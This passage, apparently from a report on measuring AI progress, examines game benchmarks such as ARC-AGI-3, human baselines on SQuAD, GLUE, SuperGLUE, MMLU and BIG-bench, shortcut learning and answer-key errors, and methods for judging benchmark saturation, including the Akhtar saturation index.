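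Transfer may work better between similar tasks. DeepMind trained *RoboCat* (2023) following Gato's procedure but only on robot tasks, 240 in total, and reported signs of transfer as it added more varied data. RoboCat still needed 100 to 1,000 demonstrations to learn each new task on a real robot. Neither system learned as quickly as a person who watches someone do the task a few times.

### Language models at chess, poker and Werewolf

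Most general systems since then have been language models, which learn from text (and often images) and were not built for games. In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched Game Arena, a website where these models play games against each other. Its opening event was a chess tournament between eight language models from six companies.

Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes a knockout with up to four games per match. OpenAI's o3 won. The knockout was mainly for show, and the lasting ranking comes from many more games between every pair of models. Google promised over a hundred matches per pair in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, while Chessdom quotes the organisers as saying 40 or more for the first chess ranking. The models received the position as text, had no tools and got no help checking whether a move was legal.

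This design has an advantage over a fixed test because the opponents improve along with the models and there is no maximum score. However, an Elo-like rating from games among language models shows only which of them is better, and it cannot be compared with a human rating or with Stockfish's. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes the launch announcement, which admitted that the models played games "not very well atm".

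In early 2026 Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk to find out who is secretly working against the group. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf ranking that January. That ranking also compares models only with each other, so it is not evidence that they can beat specialist professionals, as Libratus did.

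### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

Many books and websites discuss chess and poker, so a language model has trained on extensive material about both games before it first plays them. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well a system learns games it has never seen. Its staff invented the benchmark's 135 small puzzle games and keep 110 of them private.

The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity, and inside and outside. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

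To set the human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try candidate games. Ten people tried each game once, and successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. The foundation counts a game as solvable by humans if at least two of the ten people finished it. It states that humans can solve 100% of the games by this standard, but a typical person would fail some of them.

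The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

where the human figure comes from the middle performer among those who completed the level. If two people share the middle, it is the one who needed more actions. A model that needs twice as many actions as this person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Suppose a model completes three of five levels, using the human number of actions on the first, twice as many on the second and four times as many on the third. Its score for the game is

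(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 11%

where 15 is the sum of the weights 1 to 5. A model can earn a little extra on a level by beating the human figure, but this cannot make up for levels it fails to complete.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan.

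The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model selects, and a provider adapter, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with standard-harness scores from a news report, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

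| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had raised the issue in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions. GPT-5.6 solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a common set-up without company-specific settings makes the comparison fair. That is a good reason to use the standard harness to compare models with each other, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing them with people, since the human players could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier.

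Programs built for the benchmark belong in a separate category. In a 2025 trial with a few early games, the winning entry, a small network that learned which actions change the screen, scored 12.6%. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that used no training. It kept a map of the screens it had visited and explored it systematically, solving a median of 30 of 52 levels, far more than the leading language models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports reaching 75.6% on the public competition leaderboard by December 2026 with an openly available language model and a single graphics processor.

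Special preparation can make a model look much more general than it is. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation therefore keeps such results off its official leaderboard.

The results also show that a high score on the older puzzles does not guarantee a high score on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences between harnesses may explain some of this gap, but the older test evidently did not measure something that the games require.

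Judged by the number of actions they take, the best general-purpose models of late 2026 learn these games at least as efficiently as the median person who finishes them. This is much closer to fast learning than anything AlphaZero or Agent57 did. But Chollet's definition also takes prior knowledge into account, and the models' training data may include many similar games. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, which limits the benefit of such practice but does not rule it out.

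Counting actions also leaves out the cost of thinking. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while the human players received at most around $20 per game. The games also have no time pressure. On the fast Atari games that Fu and colleagues used, specialised agents still mostly beat general-purpose models from earlier in 2026.

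## Near-human scores on broad language tests

Between 2016 and 2022, tests of English grew from a single task to suites of up to 204 tasks, because one language model could by then attempt them all. By January 2021, systems had passed the human baselines on three well-known tests, SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. However, the systems had been trained on thousands of examples, while the people who set the baselines had usually seen a few dozen at most.

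### From one task to many

Until about 2018, developers built a separate network for each language task, such as answering questions about a text or judging film reviews. They then switched to pretraining, in which a transformer first learned to predict missing or following words in a huge amount of ordinary text. Developers fine-tuned a copy of it for each task by adjusting its weights on labelled examples. Google's BERT, released in October 2018, was the best-known network of this kind.

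A score on one task is a poor measure of how widely useful such a network is. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) therefore combined nine tasks into one benchmark. Some of the tasks had very few training examples, so a model could do well on them only by using what it had learned elsewhere.

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, could attempt a task without fine-tuning, so its weights stayed the same. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested the model by describing each task in the prompt, the text that the model receives and continues. A "zero-shot" prompt contained only an instruction, a "one-shot" prompt added one solved example, and a "few-shot" prompt usually had 10 to 100 examples.

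For a multiple-choice test, the prompt might start with a line introducing questions about high school mathematics. Up to five solved questions follow, each ending with "Answer:" and a letter. The last question ends with "Answer:" alone, and the model has to supply the letter.

One question in this format uses made-up units, in which 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The task is to find how many daps equal 42 baps, and the options are 28 (A), 21 (B), 40 (C) and 30 (D).

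The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gives A 0.21, B 0.24, C 0.37 and D 0.18. The testing program records the most probable of the four letters, C, as the model's answer, which is correct (42 baps equal 70 yaps, or 40 daps). The model gets full credit even though it gave C a probability of only 0.37.

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt or recognises the task from its training. They considered prompts with one example, or sometimes none, the fairest comparison with people, who often get an instruction and a single example. By that standard, GPT-3 was well below human level. With one example, it scored 68.9 on SuperGLUE, according to *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024). That was over 20 points lower than the score of a fine-tuned model with less than a hundredth as many weights.

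### SQuAD: finding the answer in a paragraph

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. For example, one paragraph lists drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel and hail as main forms of precipitation. One question names five of these and asks for another main form, and the answer is "graupel".

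The exact-match score counts only answers identical to one that a worker gave. The other score, F1, gives partial credit:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the system's words that are in the correct answer and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the system found. If a system answers "graupel and hail", P is 1/3 and R is 1, so F1 is 0.5, while exact match is 0.

To get a human baseline, the team collected at least three workers' answers to each question and scored one against the others. The resulting F1 of 86.8 therefore measures how closely crowdworkers agree with each other. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the leaderboard for the next version used a human F1 of 91.2, with 82.3% exact match. *NewsQA* (2016) describes another method that gave only 80.7. The choice of method alone could move the human score by about ten points, which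 is more than the lead of many systems later called superhuman.

In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the exact-match baseline, which led to headlines about machines reading better than people. Microsoft's nlnet passed the F1 baseline that September, 25 months after the first scores listed in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Part of the systems' advantage probably came from learning where answers should start and end. Two people who understand a paragraph may still highlight different stretches of it as the answer, while a system can learn the usual length from tens of thousands of examples.

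*Know What You Don't Know* (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added over 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer. It acknowledges that the earlier baseline probably underestimated human performance because it relied on one person's answers. The new baseline used a majority vote of about five answers. A BERT-based system from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company iFLYTEK passed the new baseline after ten months, in March 2019.

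### GLUE and its crowdworkers

GLUE's nine tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. The overall score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores.

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on GLUE a year after the benchmark appeared. They hired crowdworkers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and excluded anyone who got less than 65% of the examples right. Five workers then answered each of up to 500 test questions per task, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. The workers scored 87.1, compared with 80.5 for BERT and 83.9 for the best system as of May 2019.

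Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative, and their results support this. The workers scored 66.4 on the grammar task, while linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. On pairs of Quora questions, BERT beat the workers by more than 12 F1 points after training on 364,000 labelled pairs. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write concise instructions that matched the labels, and BERT had evidently learned labelling habits that nobody could explain to the workers.

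BERT's GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 75.8 when it was trained on at most 5,000 examples per task, and to 68.5 with at most 500. Human workers scored 87.1 after seeing 20 examples, though they had already been reading English for most of their lives.

By early July 2019, XLNet, a network from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, had passed the human baseline with a score of 88.4. Much of the final gain came from one task, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to. In May, no system scored above 65.1% on it, the score a system would get by always giving the more common answer. Researchers then found a way to generate extra training examples, and the best score rose to 90.4%. Because the task was one of nine, that gain adds 2.8 points to the average, more than twice XLNet's 1.3-point lead over the baseline. People still did better on the task, scoring about 96%.

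### SuperGLUE and the claim of superhuman performance

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built *SuperGLUE* from GLUE's two hardest tasks and six others chosen from about 30 proposals. They looked for tasks that systems at the time failed but most college-educated English speakers could do. In one, the system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and has to choose the more likely cause, that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass. In another, it decides whether "board" has the same meaning in "Room and board" and in a sentence about nailing boards across windows.

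The selection rules also required public training data and automatic scoring, and excluded tasks that needed specialist knowledge. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* criticises the idea that success on such a collection shows progress towards general language understanding. The objection is fair, since these rules left out most writing and all professional reading.

BERT scored 69.0 on the new test and people scored 89.8, which seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement. But a single copy of Microsoft's DeBERTa, with 1.5 billion weights, had reached 89.9 by 29 December 2020, according to *DeBERTa* (2020). A combination of several copies led the leaderboard on 6 January 2021 with 90.3, ahead of a Google system with 90.2.

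The combined DeBERTa system beat people on only three of the eight tasks:

| Task | DeBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with several correct answers (MultiRC) | 76.0 | 66.9 |
| Missing names in news stories (ReCoRD) | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 90.4 | 89.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Whether a speaker is committed to a claim (CB) | 96.7 | 97.4 |
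| Cause or effect (COPA) | 98.4 | 100 |
| Word meaning (WiC) | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 95.9 | 100 |

Without MultiRC, people would lead by 93.1 to 92.3. The superhuman average therefore depended on MultiRC, the task where people scored lowest, and there is good reason to doubt that human score. Declerck and colleagues found an error in the MultiRC answer key. For a question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Anyone who understands English would give both the same answer and get one wrong, but a system might pick up patterns in how such errors arise. The pay of the four people who set the MultiRC baseline is unknown, but those who set the ReCoRD baseline earned about $3.60 an hour.

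Most of the human scores also rest on small samples of questions. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but also that nobody had shown people to be better. Flaws in a baseline are not enough to determine how much, or even in which direction, a proper comparison would change the result.

*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) divides each DeBERTa score by the human score and takes the geometric mean, which is 0.987, just below human level. That figure includes two diagnostic sets that the official average leaves out. On the eight official tasks, the same method gives about 1.01, just above human level. The ranking therefore changed because of the extra tests rather than the kind of average.

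### Shortcut learning

A system can also score well by using cues in the wording of a test instead of solving the task, which researchers call shortcut learning. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao demonstrated this in 2019 with BERT. Each question gave a claim and a reason, and the system had to choose which of two assumptions made the reason support the claim. BERT scored up to 77%, close to the average of about 80% for people without training.

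In this dataset, the correct assumption contained the word "not" more often than the wrong one. Niven and Kao therefore trained BERT on the two assumptions alone, without the claim and the reason needed to answer the question properly, and it still scored up to 71%.

They then added a reversed copy of each question:

| | Original | Reversed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
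| Reason | People can choose not to use Google | People can choose not to use Google |
| Correct assumption | Other search engines do not redirect to Google | All other search engines redirect to Google |
| Wrong assumption | All other search engines redirect to Google | Other search engines do not redirect to Google |

Each assumption is now correct once and wrong once, so its wording no longer reveals the answer. A reader who follows the argument can still answer both versions. BERT's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, so its earlier near-human score had come almost entirely from cues in the wording.

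One of GLUE's largest tasks had a similar weakness. Crowdworkers wrote sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it, or did neither, and they often contradicted it by adding a negative word. A simple program that saw only the workers' sentences classified about 53% of them correctly, compared with a third for guessing.

At least some of the progress was real. Experts wrote a separate diagnostic set for GLUE, and two such programs got only 32.7% and 36.4% on it, so this shortcut does not work there. SuperGLUE kept the set and scored it as a correlation from −100 to 100. BERT got 23.0 in 2019, and by 2023 the leaderboard showed 72.9 for a fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM, compared with 76.6 for people. Other shortcuts may remain, but later models clearly became much better at judging what follows from a sentence.

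### MMLU and the estimated expert

Fine-tuning gives a system many chances to learn a test's peculiarities. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test designed for models that receive at most five examples per subject. Its 15,908 multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from practice exams and other free online sources.

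Crowdworkers scored 34.5% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. No group of experts took the test, so the 89.8% figure for experts is an estimate of how a hypothetical person among the best candidates in all 57 subjects would score. When a subject drew on a real exam, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exams. If they lacked such data, they made what they call an educated guess.

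Later papers dropped this distinction. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which presents DeepMind's Chinchilla, lists the 89.8% as "average human expert performance". An average candidate would score lower, so the label makes human experts look better than the evidence shows.

| Model | Date | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 60.0% |
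| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 67.6% |
| Flan-PaLM (Google) | October 2022 | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 86.4% |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 90.0% |

The averages hide large differences between subjects. GPT-3 got 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. Chinchilla passed 90% in four subjects, including sociology and international law, but did worse than Gopher in college mathematics and formal logic.

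Later scores also depended on the testing method. Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% by writing out its reasoning several times and giving the most common answer. Gemini Ultra, the first model to exceed the expert estimate, did so with a similar method that used 32 attempts per question, but it scored 83.7% when given five examples and asked to answer directly.

Some of MMLU's questions and answers contain errors. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions in each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all questions are faulty. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty. In one logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although they mean the same thing. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include.

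These errors can change a model's ranking. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in virology on all the questions, but tied for first when the faulty ones were excluded, as its score rose from 57% to 93%. In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the others, which may mean that they had memorised the official answers.

MMLU's faulty questions also make the 89.8% expert figure too high as a target. That figure comes largely from real exams, while models are scored against MMLU's flawed answer key. An expert who got 89.8% of the sound questions right and every faulty one wrong would score only about 84%. The true figure is probably between the two, since a careful reader would still choose the official answer to some faulty questions. GPT-4 may therefore have reached the level of this hypothetical expert nine months before Gemini Ultra officially passed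 it.

### BIG-bench: average and best raters

BIG-bench, published in June 2022, was designed to stay difficult as language models improved. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes 204 tasks by 450 authors from 132 institutions, chosen because they seemed beyond the models' abilities. Subjects range from biology and software to social bias and film recommendations. Anyone could propose a task, and the organisers hoped that new tasks would keep the test useful for longer. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that SuperGLUE had stayed useful for less than 18 months.

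BIG-bench's main score for each task is like the human-normalised score for Atari games, except that 0 marks poor performance, usually guessing, and 100 marks very good performance. On a four-option test, 40% correct becomes 100 × (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 20. The best models of 2022 averaged less than 20 over all the tasks. Chinchilla's 65.1% on BIG-bench is not comparable with that average because it is plain accuracy on 62 selected tasks.

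Human raters also attempted the tasks, and the organisers reported both the average and the best rater's score. In April 2022, Google announced that PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, had a higher overall score than the average rater across 58 tasks when given five examples per prompt. The average rater still did better on 35% of those tasks, and the best rater's overall score was much higher than PaLM's. The average is a weak standard for expertise because it includes people who may know nothing about a task's subject. The best-rater score may be too demanding, since a different person can be the best on each task.

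Researchers then picked out 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average rater and called them BIG-Bench Hard. When they added step-by-step solutions to the examples in the prompt in October 2022, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the tasks and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17. Some of the earlier failures had therefore come from asking for an answer straight away. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that solutions with faulty logic helped about as much as sound ones, so the examples probably taught the models little about how to reason and seem mainly to have led them to write out intermediate steps.

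### What "near-human" meant at the end of 2022

The table compares the best systems of late 2022 with the human baselines, and shows how each side had prepared.

| Test | Best system | People | Practice for the system | Practice for the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (exact match) | 90.9% | 86.8% | About 130,000 questions | Instructions only |
| GLUE | 91.3 | 87.1 | 634 to 393,000 examples per task | 20 examples per task |
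| SuperGLUE | 91.3 | 89.8 | 250 to 101,000 examples per task | 30 examples on most tasks |
| MMLU | 75.2% | 89.8% (estimated) | Five examples per subject | Study for the exam |

On the first three tests, "near-human" or "superhuman" meant that a system with extensive practice on a narrow task scored a few points above crowdworkers who had very little practice. On MMLU, the best model scored far above untrained people and about 15 points below a rough estimate for top exam candidates. On BIG-bench, the strongest claim was that PaLM had beaten the average rater on a selection of tasks.

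No single system achieved all of this. The leaders on GLUE and SuperGLUE were typically fine-tuned for each task, while a general model that relied on its prompt did much worse on the same questions. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, scored 58.0% on SuperGLUE's cause-or-effect task in one early test cited by Declerck and colleagues, compared with 50% for guessing and 100% for people. Different instructions might have raised ChatGPT's score, but the gap between it and people is very large. Outside these English tests, even specialised systems were well behind people. On XTREME, a set of tasks in dozens of languages, people scored 8 points higher than the best system.

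### The tests after 2022

General models soon closed most of these gaps. OpenAI's o1 scored 92.3% on MMLU in September 2024. If about 6.5% of the questions are faulty, little of the remaining error can come from a lack of knowledge. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93.1% on BIG-Bench Hard in June 2024, and in February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced each of the benchmark's 23 tasks with a harder one.

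By 2026, none of the five tests could show which leading model was best. Developers of large models had mostly stopped reporting scores on SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, though researchers still use these tests for small models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 language benchmarks were saturated. The study left out BIG-bench because it no longer had an up-to-date leaderboard.

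*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU and BIG-bench as stages of one process, in which models solve the easy questions first, until only the hardest distinguish one model from another. Replacing those questions requires experts who are increasingly hard to find. The history of these tests fits this account fairly well. Crowdworkers could write the questions for SQuAD in 2016, but Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 successor to MMLU, needed specialists from many academic fields.

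## What saturation is and how it is measured

People usually call tests such as SQuAD and MMLU saturated, but they use the word for several situations. Sometimes they mean that machines have just passed a human baseline, even though the benchmark may still separate good systems from better ones. They may also mean that the leading systems all score the same, which can happen when a benchmark is far from solved.

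### Human level, ceiling, stagnation and saturation

A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a system can achieve on it, given its errors and ambiguities. The table separates four situations. The figures for LiveBench (a language benchmark with regularly updated questions) and MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) come from Akhtar and colleagues.

| Situation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human level reached | The best system scores above a stated human baseline | GLUE in July 2019: XLNet 88.4, people 87.1 |
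| Ceiling reached | The best system scores close to the ceiling | ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026: GPT-6 Astra 99.9% |
| Stagnation | The scores of the leading systems do not distinguish them, but are well below the ceiling | LiveBench: five best models within 1.1 points, at about 79% |
| Saturation | The scores of the leading systems do not distinguish them and are close to the ceiling | MATH-500: five best models between 98.2% and 99.2% |

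GLUE remained useful after XLNet passed the human baseline, and the record later rose to 91.3. A researcher points out in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* that systems pass people on some benchmarks while still scoring below 90%. When GPT-6 Astra reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3, earlier models were still far below it, so the benchmark clearly separated it from them. Three other models now have nearly the same score, which brings the benchmark close to saturation.

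Stagnation can end after a breakthrough, as it did on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the example that Akhtar and colleagues give.

The ceiling is often unknown and may be well below 100%, as it is on ImageNet because of the wrong labels.

Some researchers define saturation by a fixed score threshold. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated if more than half of the tested models exceed 80% accuracy. On SNIPS, a test of recognising what a user is asking for, 32 of 41 models did so. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but did very badly on the study's other tests, so SNIPS was a poor guide to choosing a model. But the rule doesn't account for how far apart the scores are. If 41 models were spread evenly between 75% and 99%, most would exceed 80%, yet the benchmark would still distinguish them well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026),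 a review of evaluation methods, also rejects a raw score threshold as a universal criterion.

### Three shapes of progress

Ott and colleagues looked for plateaus on a much larger scale. They collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language from Papers With Code, a website that recorded published scores. About half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates, so the team grouped only the record curves with at least five entries over at least a year. A program sorted these 1,079 curves, from 654 benchmarks, by shape.

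| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% | UCF101, recognising actions in videos |
| Plateau, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS, classifying proteins |

A curve can flatten because methods stopped improving, because researchers lost interest, or because the best score reached the highest achievable level. Readers cannot tell which from the shape alone. The program treated the highest recorded result as the top of each curve, so a benchmark stuck at 60% can look the same as one stuck at 99%.

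The third group shows how risky it is to treat a plateau as a limit. Of the 619 curves in the two groups with a plateau, 241 later rose sharply. Some of the other 378 may also have risen after the data ended in 2022.

Gaps in the data make the exact shares uncertain. Ott and colleagues estimated that Papers With Code held only about a third of the papers with record results, but they based this estimate on just 14 such papers in a sample of 365. A missing record can make a curve look flat for too long and the next rise look too sudden.

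### The time it takes to reach human level

The best-known picture of saturation comes from Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*. Their chart puts different benchmarks on one scale with the formula

scaled score = (score − human) / |start − human|

where "start" is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every curve therefore begins at −1 and reaches 0 when a system matches the human baseline. Taking BERT's 69.0 as the start on SuperGLUE and 89.8 as the human score, a system with 79.4 has closed half the gap and gets −0.5. DeBERTa's 90.3 becomes about +0.02.

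The chart includes MNIST from the 1990s and GLUE from 2018, and the curves for the newer benchmarks are much steeper. Kiela and colleagues conclude that machines once took decades to pass estimated human performance and now routinely do so within a few years.

Newer tests have generally reached human level in fewer years, but this does not show that each new task was easier to master than the last. Suppose one advance brought systems to human level on every language test in 2018. A test from 1998 would have lasted 20 years and a test from 2016 only two. The date a system reaches human level also depends on how researchers scored the people, since a system passes a lower human baseline sooner.

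The chart also shows only whether systems have reached human level. Kiela and colleagues write that GLUE "saturated within a year", but the top score kept rising after that, so GLUE was not yet saturated in the stricter sense.

In 2023, Kiela and three colleagues called the chart "hopelessly outdated" in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* and added newer language benchmarks. The new curves were slightly less steep, partly because researchers by then often tested models with few or no examples of the task. BIG-Bench Hard was the only added benchmark that still showed a large gap between models and people. Our World in Data's version, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, also ends in 2023, so it misses the period when general models closed most of that gap.

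### An index based on the gap between the best models

Akhtar and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no human baseline. It compares the gap between the first and the fifth model with the error one would expect in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

s₁ and s₅ are the two scores as fractions, and m is the "effective" number of test items. The index is 1 if the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.9 or more very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and below 0.01 very low.

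Akhtar and colleagues set the effective number of items, m, to the square root of the actual number, n (m = n^α with α = 0.5). The usual statistical choice is m = n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using n would make the largest ones almost always appear unsaturated.

Suppose that the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a benchmark with 10,000 items. The choice of α then decides the result:

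| α | Effective items m | Expected error in the gap | R | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 points | 0.05 | 1.00 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4.0 points | 0.49 | 0.78 | High |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.40 points | 4.9 | Almost 0 | Very low |

The gap is about five times its expected error by the ordinary calculation, so luck in the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain it. The paper's setting still puts the benchmark in the "high saturation" group.

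A larger error is somewhat justified because scores also vary with the wording of the prompt and the testing software, and adding questions does not remove that variation. But nothing suggests that this extra error follows the square root of the test size. The formula also treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. Models usually answer the same questions and find many of the same ones hard, so the true error in the gap is probably smaller.

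Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their choices matter:

| Settings compared | Correlation of the rankings | Benchmarks at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Third model instead of fifth | 0.92 | 48% |
| α = 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23% |
| α = 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18% |

The order of the benchmarks hardly changes, so the index is reasonably good at showing that one benchmark is more saturated than another. Its levels are much less dependable, since four out of five benchmarks change level with the full test size. Akhtar and colleagues write that most of these changes are between neighbouring levels, but some are much larger. The last column below shows the results of their calculation for five of their examples, using the full number of items.

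| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index with α = 0.5 | Index with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Almost 0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Almost 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Almost 0 |

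Calculating the index with the benchmark's full size would not fix it unless the cutoffs for the saturation levels also changed. On MATH-500, the gap between the first and fifth models is 1.4 times its ordinary standard error, too small to show by the usual 95% standard that the first model is better. Yet the resulting index of 0.14 counts as low saturation.

A more basic problem is that the formula leaves out the distance to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as indistinguishable scores close to the ceiling, but they treat the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench therefore gets a higher index than MATH-500, although the best models miss about a fifth of its points. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that LiveBench has stagnated.

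The index tends to fall as scores approach 100%, because the expected error shrinks near the top of the scale. On 10,000 items, a two-point gap gives an index of 0.92 if the models score 51% and 49%, but only 0.36 if they score 99% and 97%. Anyone using the index therefore also needs to know the best score and an estimate of the ceiling.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), by other researchers, uses the same index and levels and adds seven writing benchmarks.

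### Results for 60 language benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues searched 61 reports from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba for benchmarks that developers use, then added others to cover more languages and formats. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The index does not account for the ceiling, so the 29 include stagnated benchmarks as well as saturated ones. A different α would also change the number.

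Akhtar and colleagues then looked for properties that predict saturation. When they analyzed many properties together, a benchmark's age and test set size were the most consistent predictors. Older benchmarks and those with smaller test sets tended to be more saturated.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this raw difference was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to a fixed test, but older benchmarks may instead be easier because their creators designed them for weaker models. Following the same benchmarks over several years would separate these explanations better than comparing old and new ones at a single time.

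The result for test size is partly built into the formula. More questions mean a smaller expected error and therefore a lower index, even if the models' scores are the same. Using more questions is still sensible, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

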